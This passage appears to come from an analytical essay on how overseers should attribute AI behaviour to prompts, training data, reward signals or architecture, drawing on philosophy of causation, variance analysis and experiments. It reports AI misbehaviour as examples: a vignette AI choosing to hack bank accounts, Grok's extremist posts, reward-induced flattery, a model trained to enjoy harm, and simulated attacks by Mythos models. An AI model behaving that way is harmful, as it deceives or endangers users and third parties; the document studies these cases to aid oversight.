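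That question may be where to intervene. Someone who wants a fire and can usually count on dry leaves should bring a match, and a department that wants pens available and its rules followed should stop the professor. This explains a lot, but people can't always change the rare cause. Lightning, for example, is rare, and nobody can do much about it. Some results also fit neither this idea nor the measure very well. In an experiment with animated balls, two balls had to get past barriers together to knock a third through a gate. When the barriers stopped both, participants blamed each equally often, although the measure predicts that they would blame the one that usually got stopped.

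Woodward also thinks that people sometimes select a cause that doesn't suit their own purposes. For example, a malnourished patient may catch an infection and die. The measure ranks the infection above the malnutrition because any particular infection is rarer, and a doctor filling in the death certificate would probably name the infection too. But if this infection had not killed the patient, another might have, so someone who wants to prevent such deaths should focus more on the malnutrition. A model that training has made prone to flattery is a similar case. Quite different wordings may bring out the flattery, but an investigator looking at a single conversation will be tempted to blame the user's wording.

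### Whom people blame when AI does harm

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested such judgements with people from Britain and the United States. Participants read a story in which a user, Henry Brown, asks an AI system to "generate money quickly" and the system decides by itself to hack bank accounts. They rated from 0 to 100 how far Brown and the AI each caused the losses, and answered questions about blame and foreseeability. In the first study, of 50 participants, the average causation rating was 80 for the AI and 42 for Brown.

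Two larger studies, with about 160 participants each, changed who chose the goal and the means, then swapped the roles of human and AI.

| Story | AI's causal rating | Human's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 62 | 82 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 80 | 51 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 56 | 84 |
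| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 27 | 93 |

When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants rated the human higher in either role. When one party asked only for money, participants rated the party that chose the hacking higher, but a human who made that choice was rated 93 and an AI 80. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a human to refuse an order. But participants gave similar ratings to an AI that chose only the means and one that also chose the goal, so the ratings did not simply rise with the AI's autonomy.

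A fourth study added the AI's developer, who had either ignored a security test showing that the system could attack banks or failed to run the tests. Participants gave the developer similar causal ratings in both stories. In the story without tests, they gave the developer about the same rating as the AI that did the hacking. Mentioning the developer lowered the ratings for the user, especially when the user had asked only for money, but had little effect on the ratings for the AI.

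The fifth study is the most relevant to oversight because it divided the AI into two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a software tool that carried it out. When the user asked only for money, the tool averaged 78, the language model 69 and the user 25. In the earlier study, which described the AI as one system, the user averaged 51 for the same request. Participants in the fifth study were nearly eight years older on average, so the difference may come partly from who took part, but it is large enough to suggest that people blame a user less when someone describes the AI in more detail.

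### A guide for oversight or a warning

None of Carro and Lagnado's participants rated training data or reward signals, and developers may judge more carefully than the public. But anyone investigating an AI incident similarly has to choose among many causes, and the same habits could easily affect that choice.

People tend to blame whatever is unusual or against the rules. This helps when an investigator wants to know why a chatbot has suddenly started to misbehave, because it directs attention to whatever has changed. It hinders the investigation when the fault has been there all along. It can also lead people to accept an incomplete explanation. xAI blamed Grok's claims about "white genocide" on an unauthorised prompt change, which was both rare and against the rules, so people would readily accept it as the full explanation, whether or not the model's training had made it too willing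 to obey.

Selection judgements are therefore better treated as a warning of bias than as evidence about which component matters most. Overseers can correct for some of the bias by deciding, before they look for a cause, which systems to compare and whether they want to explain the fault or prevent it. They can also ask what would stand out to someone with different expectations. Bebb and Beebee describe scientists on Venus, where lightning is common and oxygen rare, watching a forest fire on Earth through a telescope. The forest rangers blame the lightning, while the Venusians would presumably blame the oxygen. An overseer used to models that had never learned from users' ratings might likewise notice that reward signal long before an odd line in the prompt.

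## Specificity, stability and proportionality as criteria

Because people's habits and expectations affect which cause they single out, Woodward and other philosophers have looked for properties of the causal relation itself that could justify studying one cause before another. They start from a permissive definition, on which X causes Y if an intervention that changes X would change Y in at least some background conditions. Almost every component of a learned system meets this definition for almost any behaviour, so it doesn't help overseers choose which components to focus on. Specificity, stability and proportionality can help, because causes have them to different degrees.

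Suppose a system prompt names one of 50 languages and the chatbot replies in that language. The prompt's effect is specific because each of the 50 choices produces a different result. The effect is stable if the chatbot keeps to the language even when the conversation gets long, the user switches to another language or the developer updates the model. "The prompt named French" is a proportional explanation of a reply in French. Quoting the prompt's exact wording would add too much detail, since other sentences naming French would have worked as well, while "the prompt named a language" would leave out too much, since it doesn't explain why the reply wasn't in Spanish.

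Specificity therefore concerns the settings of the cause, and stability concerns everything else that might change. Proportionality concerns how someone describes the cause.

### Two kinds of specificity

Philosophers use "specificity" in two senses. In the first, a cause is specific if it has many possible states and different states produce different effects. Ideally, no two states produce the same effect, and every possible effect results from some state of the cause. A radio needs both its tuning dial and its on/off switch, but only the dial comes close to this ideal.

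Waters used this sense to defend biologists' focus on DNA. *Causal selection in context* explains that in cells like ours, DNA is not the only factor that actually varies and affects the finished RNA. According to the paper, Waters therefore added another reason for singling DNA out: changes to its sequence alter the RNA in many different and very specific ways.

In the second sense, a cause is specific if it has only one effect and that effect has only one cause. A reward for agreeable answers would probably fail this test, because it could change a model's tone, its accuracy and its willingness to criticise. Such a cause is awkward to adjust because any change affects several things at once. But it may still deserve close study, just as smoking deserves more attention because it causes many diseases.

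### Measuring specificity in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a measure of the first kind of specificity. It uses mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a cause C and an effect E,

I(Ĉ; E) = H(E) − H(E | Ĉ).

H(E) is the uncertainty about the effect, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and four equally likely outcomes have 2. H(E | Ĉ) is the average uncertainty that remains once someone knows the state of the cause. The hat on C means that an experimenter sets the cause by intervention. Without this condition, the measure could count a correlation as causation.

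As an invented example, take a prompt with four equally likely settings, each giving a different answer. The architecture either works or fails, regardless of the prompt, and when it fails the output is always the same error message. Let w be the probability that it works. The calculation has three steps:

1. Someone who knows only the prompt is still unsure whether the architecture worked. That uncertainty is h(w) = −w log₂ w − (1 − w) log₂(1 − w).
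2. Someone who knows only whether the architecture worked faces 2 bits of uncertainty if it did and none if it failed, which averages 2w.
3. The total uncertainty about the output is h(w) + 2w. Subtracting what remains in each case gives 2w bits for the prompt and h(w) bits for the architecture.

| How often the architecture works | Prompt (bits) | Architecture (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.47 |
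| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 |

The prompt and the architecture work the same way in every row, and only the frequency of failure changes. Yet the architecture scores higher than the prompt in the first row, ties with it in the second and scores lower in the other two. Griffiths and colleagues show that a cause's specificity is well defined only given a probability distribution over its states. The other cause's distribution also matters here, because the prompt's score rises from 0.2 to 2 even though the four prompts are equally likely in every row.

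Overseers therefore have to decide which distribution suits their question. In a finished product whose architecture always works, the architecture scores zero. In Waters's terms, it is then only a potential difference maker. An engineer comparing experimental designs, half of which fail, would get a tie from the same measure. Both results are correct, but they are about different populations. (Variance shares depend on the population too.)

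A more serious problem for safety work is that the measure treats all differences between outputs as equally important. If a model attacks outsiders in one conversation in a thousand, a component that determines when it attacks carries only about 0.011 bits of information about whether it will, while a component that determines which of two equally common greetings it uses carries one bit. Ranking components by bits could therefore lead overseers to watch the component that chooses the greeting more closely than the one that controls the attacks.

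Mutual information also ignores redundant settings. If the prompt had eight equally likely wordings, two for each answer, it would still carry 2 bits when the architecture always works. Bourrat (2019), in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, argues that most attempts to measure specificity have captured only one of at least two concepts. His alternative measures how close the relation is to one-to-one, by adding the uncertainty that remains in each direction:

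H(C | E) + H(E | C).

A lower sum means a closer match. Four wordings that each produce a different answer score 0. Eight wordings that produce four answers, with two wordings per answer, score 1, because someone who sees the answer still can't tell which of the two wordings produced it.

### Two kinds of stability

A causal relation is stable to the extent that it still holds when background conditions change. A background condition is anything the descriptions of the cause and effect don't specify. For example, pressing a car's accelerator speeds up the car only if the pedal is properly connected to the engine. That connection is a background condition because neither "pressing the accelerator" nor "the car speeds up" mentions it.

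Stability is easy to confuse with strength, which is how much a cause raises the probability of its effect on average. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo point out in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (2018) that two equally strong relations can differ in stability. As a hypothetical example, one instruction might cut a chatbot's rate of flattery by 30 percentage points in every language. Another might cut it by 60 points in English, which accounts for half of all conversations, and have no effect in other languages. Both instructions have the same average effect, but the first is more stable. An overseer who tested the second only in English would overestimate its average effect by a factor of two.

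Blanchard and colleagues also argue that philosophers use "stability" for two separate virtues, which they call breadth and guidance. A causal claim is broader than another if it holds in more background conditions. Suppose a gene makes people take risks. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" holds only for carriers who can afford to jump and live near somewhere to do it, while "the gene causes risk-taking" holds for many more carriers.

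One claim gives more guidance than another if it states a condition that the other leaves out. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" and "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" hold in exactly the same cases, because only the low-density kind is harmful. The second claim is better because it tells people which kind to worry about.

xAI's explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 could be improved in either direction. "The outdated instruction made Grok post antisemitic remarks" has obvious exceptions. A broader claim is that the instruction made Grok copy the tone of whatever posts it was answering. A more guiding one is that the instruction made Grok post antisemitic remarks when it was answering extremist posts. The broader claim would help an overseer predict what else the instruction might do, and the more guiding claim would help one reproduce the fault.

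### Proportionality and the wrong level of detail

The standard example of proportionality is a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. It sees a scarlet chip and pecks. "It pecked because the chip was red" seems a better explanation than "it pecked because the chip was scarlet".

Woodward's original definition of proportionality requires a description of the cause to give accurate information about when the effect would have been different, and to give only that information. In the pigeon example, a bird trained to peck only at red chips pecks at a scarlet one. "Scarlet or not scarlet" fails the first requirement because it implies that the pigeon would have ignored a crimson chip. A list of a hundred shades fails the second because many changes of shade make no difference to the pecking. "Red or not red" meets both requirements.

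Franklin-Hall (2014) argues in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* that this definition can't pick out the right level of detail. A variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan, passes both parts of the test as well as "red or not red" does, because the pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. A variable that passes can always be built this way, at any level of detail, by pairing a description of what happened with one equally detailed alternative that would have changed the result.

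We could rule out the scarlet and cyan variable by requiring the settings to cover every way the effect, or its absence, could have come about, but this requirement is too strong. The pigeon might also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its brain. The preferred explanation would then be that it pecked because of a red chip, or food, or tickling, or electrical stimulation. An ecologist would have to explain a fall in the number of rabbits by "more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit flu, or an earthquake". Scientists don't explain things this way, because such a list gives little information about what happened.

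Requiring stability as well does not rule out uninformative causes. A long list depends on more background conditions, which can make it less stable. The red chip works only in adequate light, for example, and the food may work only if air carries its smell. But Franklin-Hall shows that one can write all these conditions into the cause. The resulting variable has two settings, "any complete situation in which the pigeon would peck" and "any other situation". It is proportional, exhaustive and perfectly stable, but almost useless. A developer could likewise explain flattery by "whatever combination of data, reward signal and prompt makes a model flatter".

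### Replies to Franklin-Hall

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, accepts that the original definition was inadequate. He now says that, other things being equal, we should prefer the explanation that more fully represents what the effect depends on. "Red or not red" is therefore a better variable than "scarlet or cyan", which leaves out what the pigeon would do with any other colour.

Woodward also drops the requirement that every change in the cause must change the effect, because of an example from Shapiro and Sober in which setting a cause to either 3 or 22 gives 6. It would be absurd to deny that setting the cause to 3 produced the 6 just because 22 would have done so too.

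He objects that the long list lumps together things an experimenter can change separately. The experimenter can change the chip's colour without tickling the pigeon, and can block its view of the chip without affecting its response to tickling. Combining these into a single variable hides what would happen in each case.

Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing what each explanation implies. The "red" explanation implies everything the scarlet and cyan explanation does, and more. The long list does not imply everything the "red" explanation does. It leaves open the possibility that the pigeon pecked because someone tickled it, so it doesn't imply that changing the colour alone would have stopped the pecking.

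McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, instead restricts which variables are allowed. A variable's values must cover all the possibilities under consideration, and no two of them may occur together. Scarlet and cyan normally don't cover all the colours a chip could be, but they would near a factory that made chips only in those two colours. Which cause is proportional therefore depends on which alternatives are under consideration.

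These replies deal well with the lumping problem, the part of the objection that matters most for oversight. Developers can change data, reward signals and prompts separately, so an explanation that merges them loses useful information. Anthropic's experiment with flawed training environments did not vary the tasks and the scoring rules separately, so it does not show whether correcting the scoring rules alone would have been enough.

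Woodward offers no general rule for when to separate variables and when to combine them. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (Gebharter, 2023) uses information theory to define proportionality more precisely, but someone must still choose the variables before applying a measure.

Woodward's revised view also explains when an overseer may safely ignore detail. Once someone knows a gas's temperature and other large-scale properties, the positions of its individual molecules make almost no further difference to its large-scale behaviour. If a short summary of a model's weights similarly captured everything relevant to flattery, nobody would need to examine the billions of individual weights. Only experiments can show whether such a summary exists, and OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o evidently did not provide one.

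### How the components compare

Philosophers developed these criteria mostly with examples from biology and medicine. Applying them to the components of an AI system is an extrapolation, and the rankings in this table are rough.

| Criterion | Order, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Specificity, for the content of a reply | Prompt, data, reward signal, architecture |
| Stability, across prompts and models | Architecture, data, reward signal, prompt |
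| Proportionality, for a new version that flatters users | Reward signal, data, prompt, architecture |

The prompt ranks highest on specificity because different questions usually get different answers. Training data can also have specific effects, since changing the data about one person may change answers about that person and little else. A reward signal tends to shape broad habits, and a developer can hardly use architecture to select one answer over another.

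Architecture, which ranked last before, ranks first for stability. For instance, the short reach of attention in most of Olmo 3's layers stays the same whatever the prompt or the training data. Data and reward signals can both have effects that persist when the prompt changes, as OpenAI found when its models mentioned goblins without the Nerdy personality. Data probably ranks above reward signals because fine-tuning examples supply the answers to imitate, while the same reward could have different effects on two models that initially behave differently.

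The prompt comes last because its effects depend heavily on the model that receives it. AISI's simulated scenarios with Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 showed that a prompt that often leads one model to attack may be almost harmless with its successor. A prompt can also affect two behaviours of the same model differently. For example, AISI's clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers about the attack but not its attack rate.

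This instability matters less to someone overseeing a single finished model, because the weights are fixed and only changes in the rest of the conversation or the surrounding software can disrupt the prompt's effect. A regulator writing rules for many models has more reason to worry about it.

Proportionality is harder to use for ranking components. Franklin-Hall distinguishes explanations that cite separate causes of a car crash, such as a wet road and an angry driver, from explanations that describe one cause, such as the car's speed, in more or less detail ("50 miles an hour" or "over 30"). Woodward's proportionality test compares explanations of the second kind, so strictly speaking it ranks descriptions rather than components.

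Some components are easier than others to describe at the right level. If a new version flatters users in response to most prompts, "the reward signal favoured agreeable answers" may be about the right level of description. To describe the data at that level, somebody would first have to find a pattern such as "many examples praised the user" among perhaps millions of examples. Any single prompt would be too narrow an explanation. The architecture wouldn't explain the change if the previous version had the same architecture and didn't flatter users. But to explain why Grok behaved as it did on 8 July and not on 6 July, the prompt would rank first, because it contained the outdated instruction.

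### The problem of variable choice

These rankings also depend on how finely one divides each component. In *The problem of variable choice*, Woodward (2016) observes that many causal inference methods give different results for the same system when researchers use different variables. He assumes that some choices of variables are better than others and defends several criteria for choosing among them.

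A cause with n settings can carry at most log₂ n bits, so the number of settings limits its specificity. In the example above, the prompt had four settings and the architecture had two, so the architecture could score at most 1 bit. Someone could just as well describe the prompt as "Nerdy or not Nerdy" and the architecture as one of 1,000 designs. The prompt could then score at most 1 bit, while the architecture could score almost 10.

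The description of the behaviour matters in the same way. If the only question is whether a reply mentions goblins, no component can carry more than 1 bit of information about the behaviour, and the enormous number of possible prompts gives the prompt no advantage. The prompt therefore ranks first for specificity partly because people usually describe prompts word by word but call most architectures simply "transformers".

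One suggestion, which Franklin-Hall credits to Campbell, is to prefer variables that people can already manipulate. This suits oversight quite well, because developers can rewrite a system prompt, remove a reward signal or filter a dataset, and it makes sense to describe each component by the changes they could make. However, the choice then depends on current tools. Individual weights would rank low because developers rarely know which ones to alter to correct a particular fault, and a better editing method could raise their rank without any change in how the model works.

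## The share of variation in behaviour that a component explains

Researchers can also compare components by varying two or more of them together and measuring how much of the variation in behaviour each explains. If a chatbot's flattery differs greatly between training sets but barely between prompts, training explains the larger share. Unlike a measure in bits, this share reflects how large the differences in behaviour are, and it is easy to quote as a ranking, such as "80% training, 20% prompt". But the figures depend heavily on which versions of each component the researchers compared and how they counted effects that depend on a combination of components.

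### How analysis of variance divides up a score

The usual method is analysis of variance. In the two-way version, researchers combine every version of one component with every version of another and measure the behaviour each time. Let Yᵢⱼ be the score with prompt i and training j. Then

Yᵢⱼ = m + pᵢ + tⱼ + gᵢⱼ.

Here m is the average of all the scores, pᵢ is how far the average for prompt i lies from m, and tⱼ is the same for training j. The remainder, gᵢⱼ, is the interaction, which is how far a combination departs from what the two separate effects would add up to. With n prompts and k kinds of training, squaring these terms and adding them up gives three sums of squares:

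- for training, n × Σ tⱼ²
- for prompts, k × Σ pᵢ²
- for the interaction, Σ gᵢⱼ² over all the combinations

Together they equal the total variation around m, and each one divided by the total is a variance share.

Suppose a model flatters only if its training rewarded flattery and the prompt also invites it. These are invented scores on a flattery scale:

| | Neutral prompt | Inviting prompt |
|---|---|---|
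| Ordinary training | 0 | 0 |
| Training that rewarded flattery | 0 | 8 |

The overall average is 2. The two prompts average 0 and 4, and so do the two kinds of training, so each component has a sum of squares of 2 × (2² + 2²) = 16. The interaction is 2 or −2 in every cell, so its sum of squares is also 16. The total is 48, and training, prompt and interaction each account for a third of the variation.

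The four scores don't determine which component should get credit for the interaction, since the flattery needed both. If researchers leave the interaction out, training and the prompt get 50% each. If they count it towards the prompt, the prompt gets 67% and training 33%.

### Trained character against prompt

*Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) used this method to compare prompts with character training, which is fine-tuning that aims to give a model a particular personality. The experiment used versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with about 7 billion weights. Other researchers had already fine-tuned these versions to follow a "constitution", which here means a list of 10 to 15 first-person statements describing one trait.

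The experiment tested three traits: loving, sarcastic and misaligned, which included taking pleasure in causing harm. Each of the three trained models received each of the three constitutions as a system prompt, making nine combinations. The scores came from the method introduced in *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025). Language models answer the same questions, here moral dilemmas, and judge which of two answers fits a constitution better. The method turns these judgements into ratings like those of chess players, giving more weight to judges that score well themselves.

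| Scale | Training | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Loving | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| Sarcasm | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| Misalignment | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| Pooled | 78.5% | 21.5% |

Training explains much more of the variation than the prompt does overall, but less on misalignment, which is probably the scale that matters most for safety. The paper describes the pooled split as an average across the three constitutions, but the plain average of the prompt shares is 30.3%, which doesn't match the pooled figure. Pooling may have given more weight to the scales on which scores varied most.

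*Side Effects of Character Training* treats the results as good news, because a loving prompt could undo most of the misaligned model's bad traits while the loving model resisted harmful prompts. The scores of individual combinations may support this, but the 57.4% figure does not, because it covers all nine combinations. A prompt that made the loving model worse would have raised it just as much as one that made the misaligned model better.

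The paper also leaves out the interaction between training and prompts. It divides the sum of squares for training by the combined sum for training and prompts only, and it does not publish the size of the remainder. If the interaction made up half of all the variation, the pooled shares would fall to about 39% for training and 11% for prompts. Leaving it out is a serious omission because an interaction is present whenever a prompt changes one character but not another. With a single rating per combination, the analysis also can't separate a real interaction from measurement error.

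A design this small can show that prompts sometimes change a trained character considerably, at least in this model, but not that training generally matters more than three times as much as prompts. The researchers chose the three characters and three prompts deliberately, and the shares have no margins of error. The prompts may also have been weaker than the training, and more effective prompts could easily have explained a larger share of the variation. In a larger part of the same study, the mathematical constitution raised the model's mathematical rating by 223 points when used for training but lowered it by 26 when used as a prompt.

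Chang and colleagues had earlier found almost the opposite split. They combined five models from different developers with five personas, such as "empathetic" and "corporate", and measured kindness. The persona in the prompt accounted for 79% of the variance and the model for 21%.

Part of the difference may come from the formula. Chang and colleagues divided the variance into differences between the models' averages and differences within each model. The second part includes the interaction, so their formula attributes the whole interaction to the prompt. *Side Effects of Character Training* cites them as a precedent for dropping the interaction, but their formula includes it. Chang and colleagues also analysed raw scores, while the later study analysed ratings based on the logarithms of those scores. Two effects that multiply on the first scale add on the second, so changing the scale can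 create or remove an interaction.

The range of models probably matters more. Five general-purpose assistants are likely to differ much less in kindness than a loving model and one trained to enjoy causing harm.

### Lewontin's objection

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) explained why such shares are a poor guide to causes. He was criticising how people used heritability, the share of variation in a trait that is associated with genetic differences. Some people had thought that if IQ was highly heritable, better schools could do little to raise it.

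Richard Lewontin wrote that if two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would be absurd. Analysis of variance avoids this problem by explaining differences between walls instead of how any one wall was made. The result therefore depends on which walls are compared.

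The simplest possible mechanism shows how much this matters. Let a behaviour Y be the sum of a training effect T and a prompt effect P that vary independently. Training's share is

Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(P)).

If T has a variance of 4 and P has a variance of 1, training explains 4/5 of the variance in Y, or 80%. If the models compared have more similar training, so that the variance of T falls to 0.25, training explains only 0.25/1.25, or 20%. Raising T by one point still raises Y by one point, because Y = T + P in both cases. The experiments that attributed 78.5% to training and 79% to the persona could therefore both be correct, even if training and prompts work the same way in both.

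Lewontin recommended studying the norm of reaction, biologists' term for the full table of results for each combination of genes and environment. The table of invented flattery scores is a small example. An overseer can see from it that removing either the reward for flattery or the inviting prompt would be enough to stop the flattery, which the shares of one third each don't show. The table also illustrates Lewontin's point that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. The variance across all four combinations is 12, but if every user switched to the inviting prompt, the scores would be 0 and 8, with a variance of 16.

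Changing a component can have a large effect even if its share is low. Lewontin noted that a trait can have a heritability of 100% in one population and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. Likewise, a system prompt shared by every model in a comparison has a share of zero but may be what Waters calls a potential difference maker.

Lewontin thought analysis of variance could recover how causes work only when their effects add up, so that the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment. But he thought people usually assumed additivity without evidence, and he urged them to stop "estimating useless quantities".

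That seems too harsh for oversight, because an overseer sometimes wants to know about a particular population. A regulator with a month to examine the chatbots now on sale has good reason to ask whether their behaviour differs more between products or between the prompts that people commonly use. *Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of Lewontin's work, raises the question of whether to use an even distribution, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that actually exists. This regulator should use the last of these.

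### Shares for other behaviours

A component's share can also vary greatly with the behaviour. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, running each of 10 prompts 100 times on each model. The repetition let them separate interactions between model and prompt from random variation between replies.

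| Source of variation | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Interaction | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Prompts can have a large effect on the number of ideas even though they explained only 4.2% of its variation here. None of the 10 prompts was about quantity, as Haase and colleagues acknowledge, and one that asked for exactly five ideas would presumably have had a large effect. The share for originality also depends on the choice of prompts. Some gave the model a creative persona or told it to avoid generic ideas, while others only added spelling mistakes or changed the order of the instructions. If all 10 had been of the second kind, they would probably have explained much less of the variation in originality.

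"Model" is also a broad label, covering architecture, data, reward signals and the provider's default settings, so the 40.9% attributed to the model does not show which of these to inspect. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, similarly criticises Lewontin's own examples for not clearly separating effects from measurable factors. Finding that plant varieties differ in height is much easier than finding the genes responsible, and an overseer who knows only that two models differ must still find out what causes the difference.

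Interactions between components can be too large for any simple ranking. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three models of similar size on truthfulness, social bias, hate speech and unnecessary refusals, varying the prompt's wording, the number of worked examples and how randomly the model picked each token. These settings explained more variation than the choice of model on every test except truthfulness. But interactions made up 41–54% of the variation, so Li and colleagues treat the result only as a rough indication.

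On the refusal test, which was also scored in a second way, changing the settings could produce any of the six possible rankings of the three models. Anyone who claims that one of them refuses less often than another therefore needs to state the settings.

### Whether the dataset determines everything

Some people who train models think that data matters far more than the other components. In *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, Betker (2023), then an OpenAI employee, concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". Betker had trained many generative models and noticed that different designs produced much the same results from the same data, provided they had enough weights and training time.

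The post contains no measurements, but the observation is plausible. It may partly reflect the narrow range of architectures that people train at scale. People soon abandon designs that fit data badly, and the remaining designs may well give similar results. Architecture would then explain only a small share of the variation in behaviour, even though it still matters. A network that received only the previous word as input could not answer a question about the previous sentence, however good its training text was.

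Betker's "nothing else" is harder to defend. In the character-training experiment, the same trained model behaved differently under different prompts. Betker could reply that the prompt is an input and the dataset determines how the model responds to each input. But that reply doesn't cover reward signals, which contain no text to imitate. OpenAI's audit of the Nerdy reward suggests that a score alone can make a habit more common. The claim is therefore much stronger for models that only learn to imitate a dataset, as in Betker's examples, than for chatbots after reinforcement learning.

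A more careful argument gives data the main credit for scaling laws. These are regular relationships between a model's prediction error and the resources that go into training it. A simple form is

L = A × C^(−α),

where L is the error, C is the amount of computation, and A and α are constants. Natural text contains a few strong patterns and a very long tail of weaker ones. According to this argument, any sufficiently flexible network learns the strong patterns first and then works its way down the tail, so the data produces the general shape of the curve. The architecture still affects the constants.

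This argument is less vulnerable to Lewontin's objection, because it is about how the error would respond to a change in the data. Researchers can test it by training one architecture on artificial data with a different mixture of patterns. But even a small change in the constants can matter. If α is 0.05 and one design's A is 5% higher, that design needs 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7 times, as much computation to reach the same error. Prediction error is also only one aspect of behaviour, and two models with equal error could flatter their users at very different rates.

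### Comparisons that hold other components fixed

Experiments that change only one component are better evidence on these claims. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained 18 small language models on the same text in the same order. The models used three architectures: the transformer, Mamba and RWKV. The last two process text without a transformer's attention.

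The models learned in similar phases. Their predictions first reflected the frequency of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences. From the 80th training step on, the probabilities that different architectures gave to the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93.

This supports Betker's claim about architecture, though a correlation of 0.93 still leaves about 14% of the variation unshared. The models were also tiny, with 130 to 169 million weights, and trained for only 4,000 steps. Average agreement on ordinary words could easily hide a difference in some rare behaviour. Michaelov and colleagues found the same phases in models trained on a second dataset, but they compared each model with word counts from its own training text. The models learned in a similar order, but what they learned could still depend on the data.

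The other controlled comparisons come from vision models, where developers have tried a wider variety of training objectives. An objective is the task that training makes the network better at, such as naming the object in a picture or matching pictures to captions. In reinforcement learning, the reward signal defines the objective.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) analysed the internal activity of 162 networks as they processed photographs of objects. It split each network's activity into 50 patterns and scored how consistently each pattern reappeared in the other networks. It then compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one component. Shkolnikov (2026) measured how well a simple formula could predict finger-joint angles from a network's internal activity, using R², the proportion of variance in the angles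 that the formula accounted for.

| Component varied | Range | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 networks of four types, same images and task | About 7% of variance in consistency, not statistically significant | Mahner and colleagues |
| Objective | 23 networks, tasks from removing noise to naming objects | About 60% of variance in consistency | Mahner and colleagues |
| Data | 12 networks, smaller or larger version of one image collection | No detectable difference | Mahner and colleagues |
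| Data | Four networks, faces only or more varied images | Consistency of 0.056 for faces, 0.102–0.106 for varied objects | Mahner and colleagues |
| Architecture | Two designs, same images and objective | R² differed by 0.026 | Shkolnikov |
| Data | One design, smaller or larger image collection | R² rose by 0.050 | Shkolnikov |

The two data comparisons by Mahner and colleagues illustrate Lewontin's point. Data made no detectable difference when both collections contained a broad mixture of objects, but consistency was much lower in the network trained only on faces. Someone who ran only the first comparison might conclude that data hardly matters.

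The small groups also make it hard to rule out effects. The margin of error for architecture extends up to 29% of the variance. Another comparison covered nine networks with three objectives. The objective accounted for an estimated 38% of the variance, but this was not statistically significant with so few networks.

Shkolnikov argues that the objective matters more than architecture, because networks trained without category labels, or on pictures with captions, scored about 0.15 higher than those trained only to name objects. That comparison did not hold the training data fixed, so the data may explain some of the gap. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of images to test whether two models that resembled each other on one set also did so on another. The objective had the clearest influence, and architecture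 had little. But only models trained on pictures with captions had used the largest datasets, so this study could not fully separate the objective from the training data either.

The 23 networks trained on different tasks are the best evidence against the "nothing else" claim, since they had the same architecture and training images. Their tasks varied far more than the pretraining objectives of language models, nearly all of which learn to predict the next token. In a comparison of today's language models, the pretraining objective would therefore probably explain a small share of the variation in behaviour, mainly because developers rarely change it.

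## Architecture or data: the dispute over how image generators produce new pictures

Betker's claim that the dataset determines everything has a counterpart in research on image generators. Many of these are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in small steps. Researchers disagree about whether the network's architecture or the training data explains why these models produce new pictures instead of copying the training images. The dispute is a good test of whether researchers can divide credit between two components, because the models are small enough to retrain many times and parts of the theory have exact solutions.

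### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Training a diffusion model has three steps, which the software repeats for many images and many levels of noise:

1. It mixes a training image x₀ with random noise ε to get a noisy image, √α × x₀ + √(1 − α) × ε. With α near 1 the image is almost clean, and with α at 0 it is pure noise.
2. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level, and estimates the clean image.
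3. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the original.

To make a picture, the software starts with pure noise. A network called a denoiser estimates the clean image, and the software moves the noisy image a little way towards that estimate. It repeats this at lower and lower noise levels until no noise remains.

The puzzle is that the best possible denoiser, meaning the one with the lowest training error, would be useless. Mathematicians can write it down exactly. Its estimate is a weighted average of all the training images, in which image i has a weight proportional to

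exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²).

Here dᵢ is the distance from the noisy picture to training image i (after multiplying that image by √α), and σ² = 1 − α is the variance of the noise. Suppose there are only two training images and their squared distances differ by 0.2. The nearer image gets 55% of the weight when σ² is 0.5, and 99.995% when σ² has fallen to 0.01. Moving the picture towards the nearer image raises that image's weight further, and by the end the picture is a copy of one training image.

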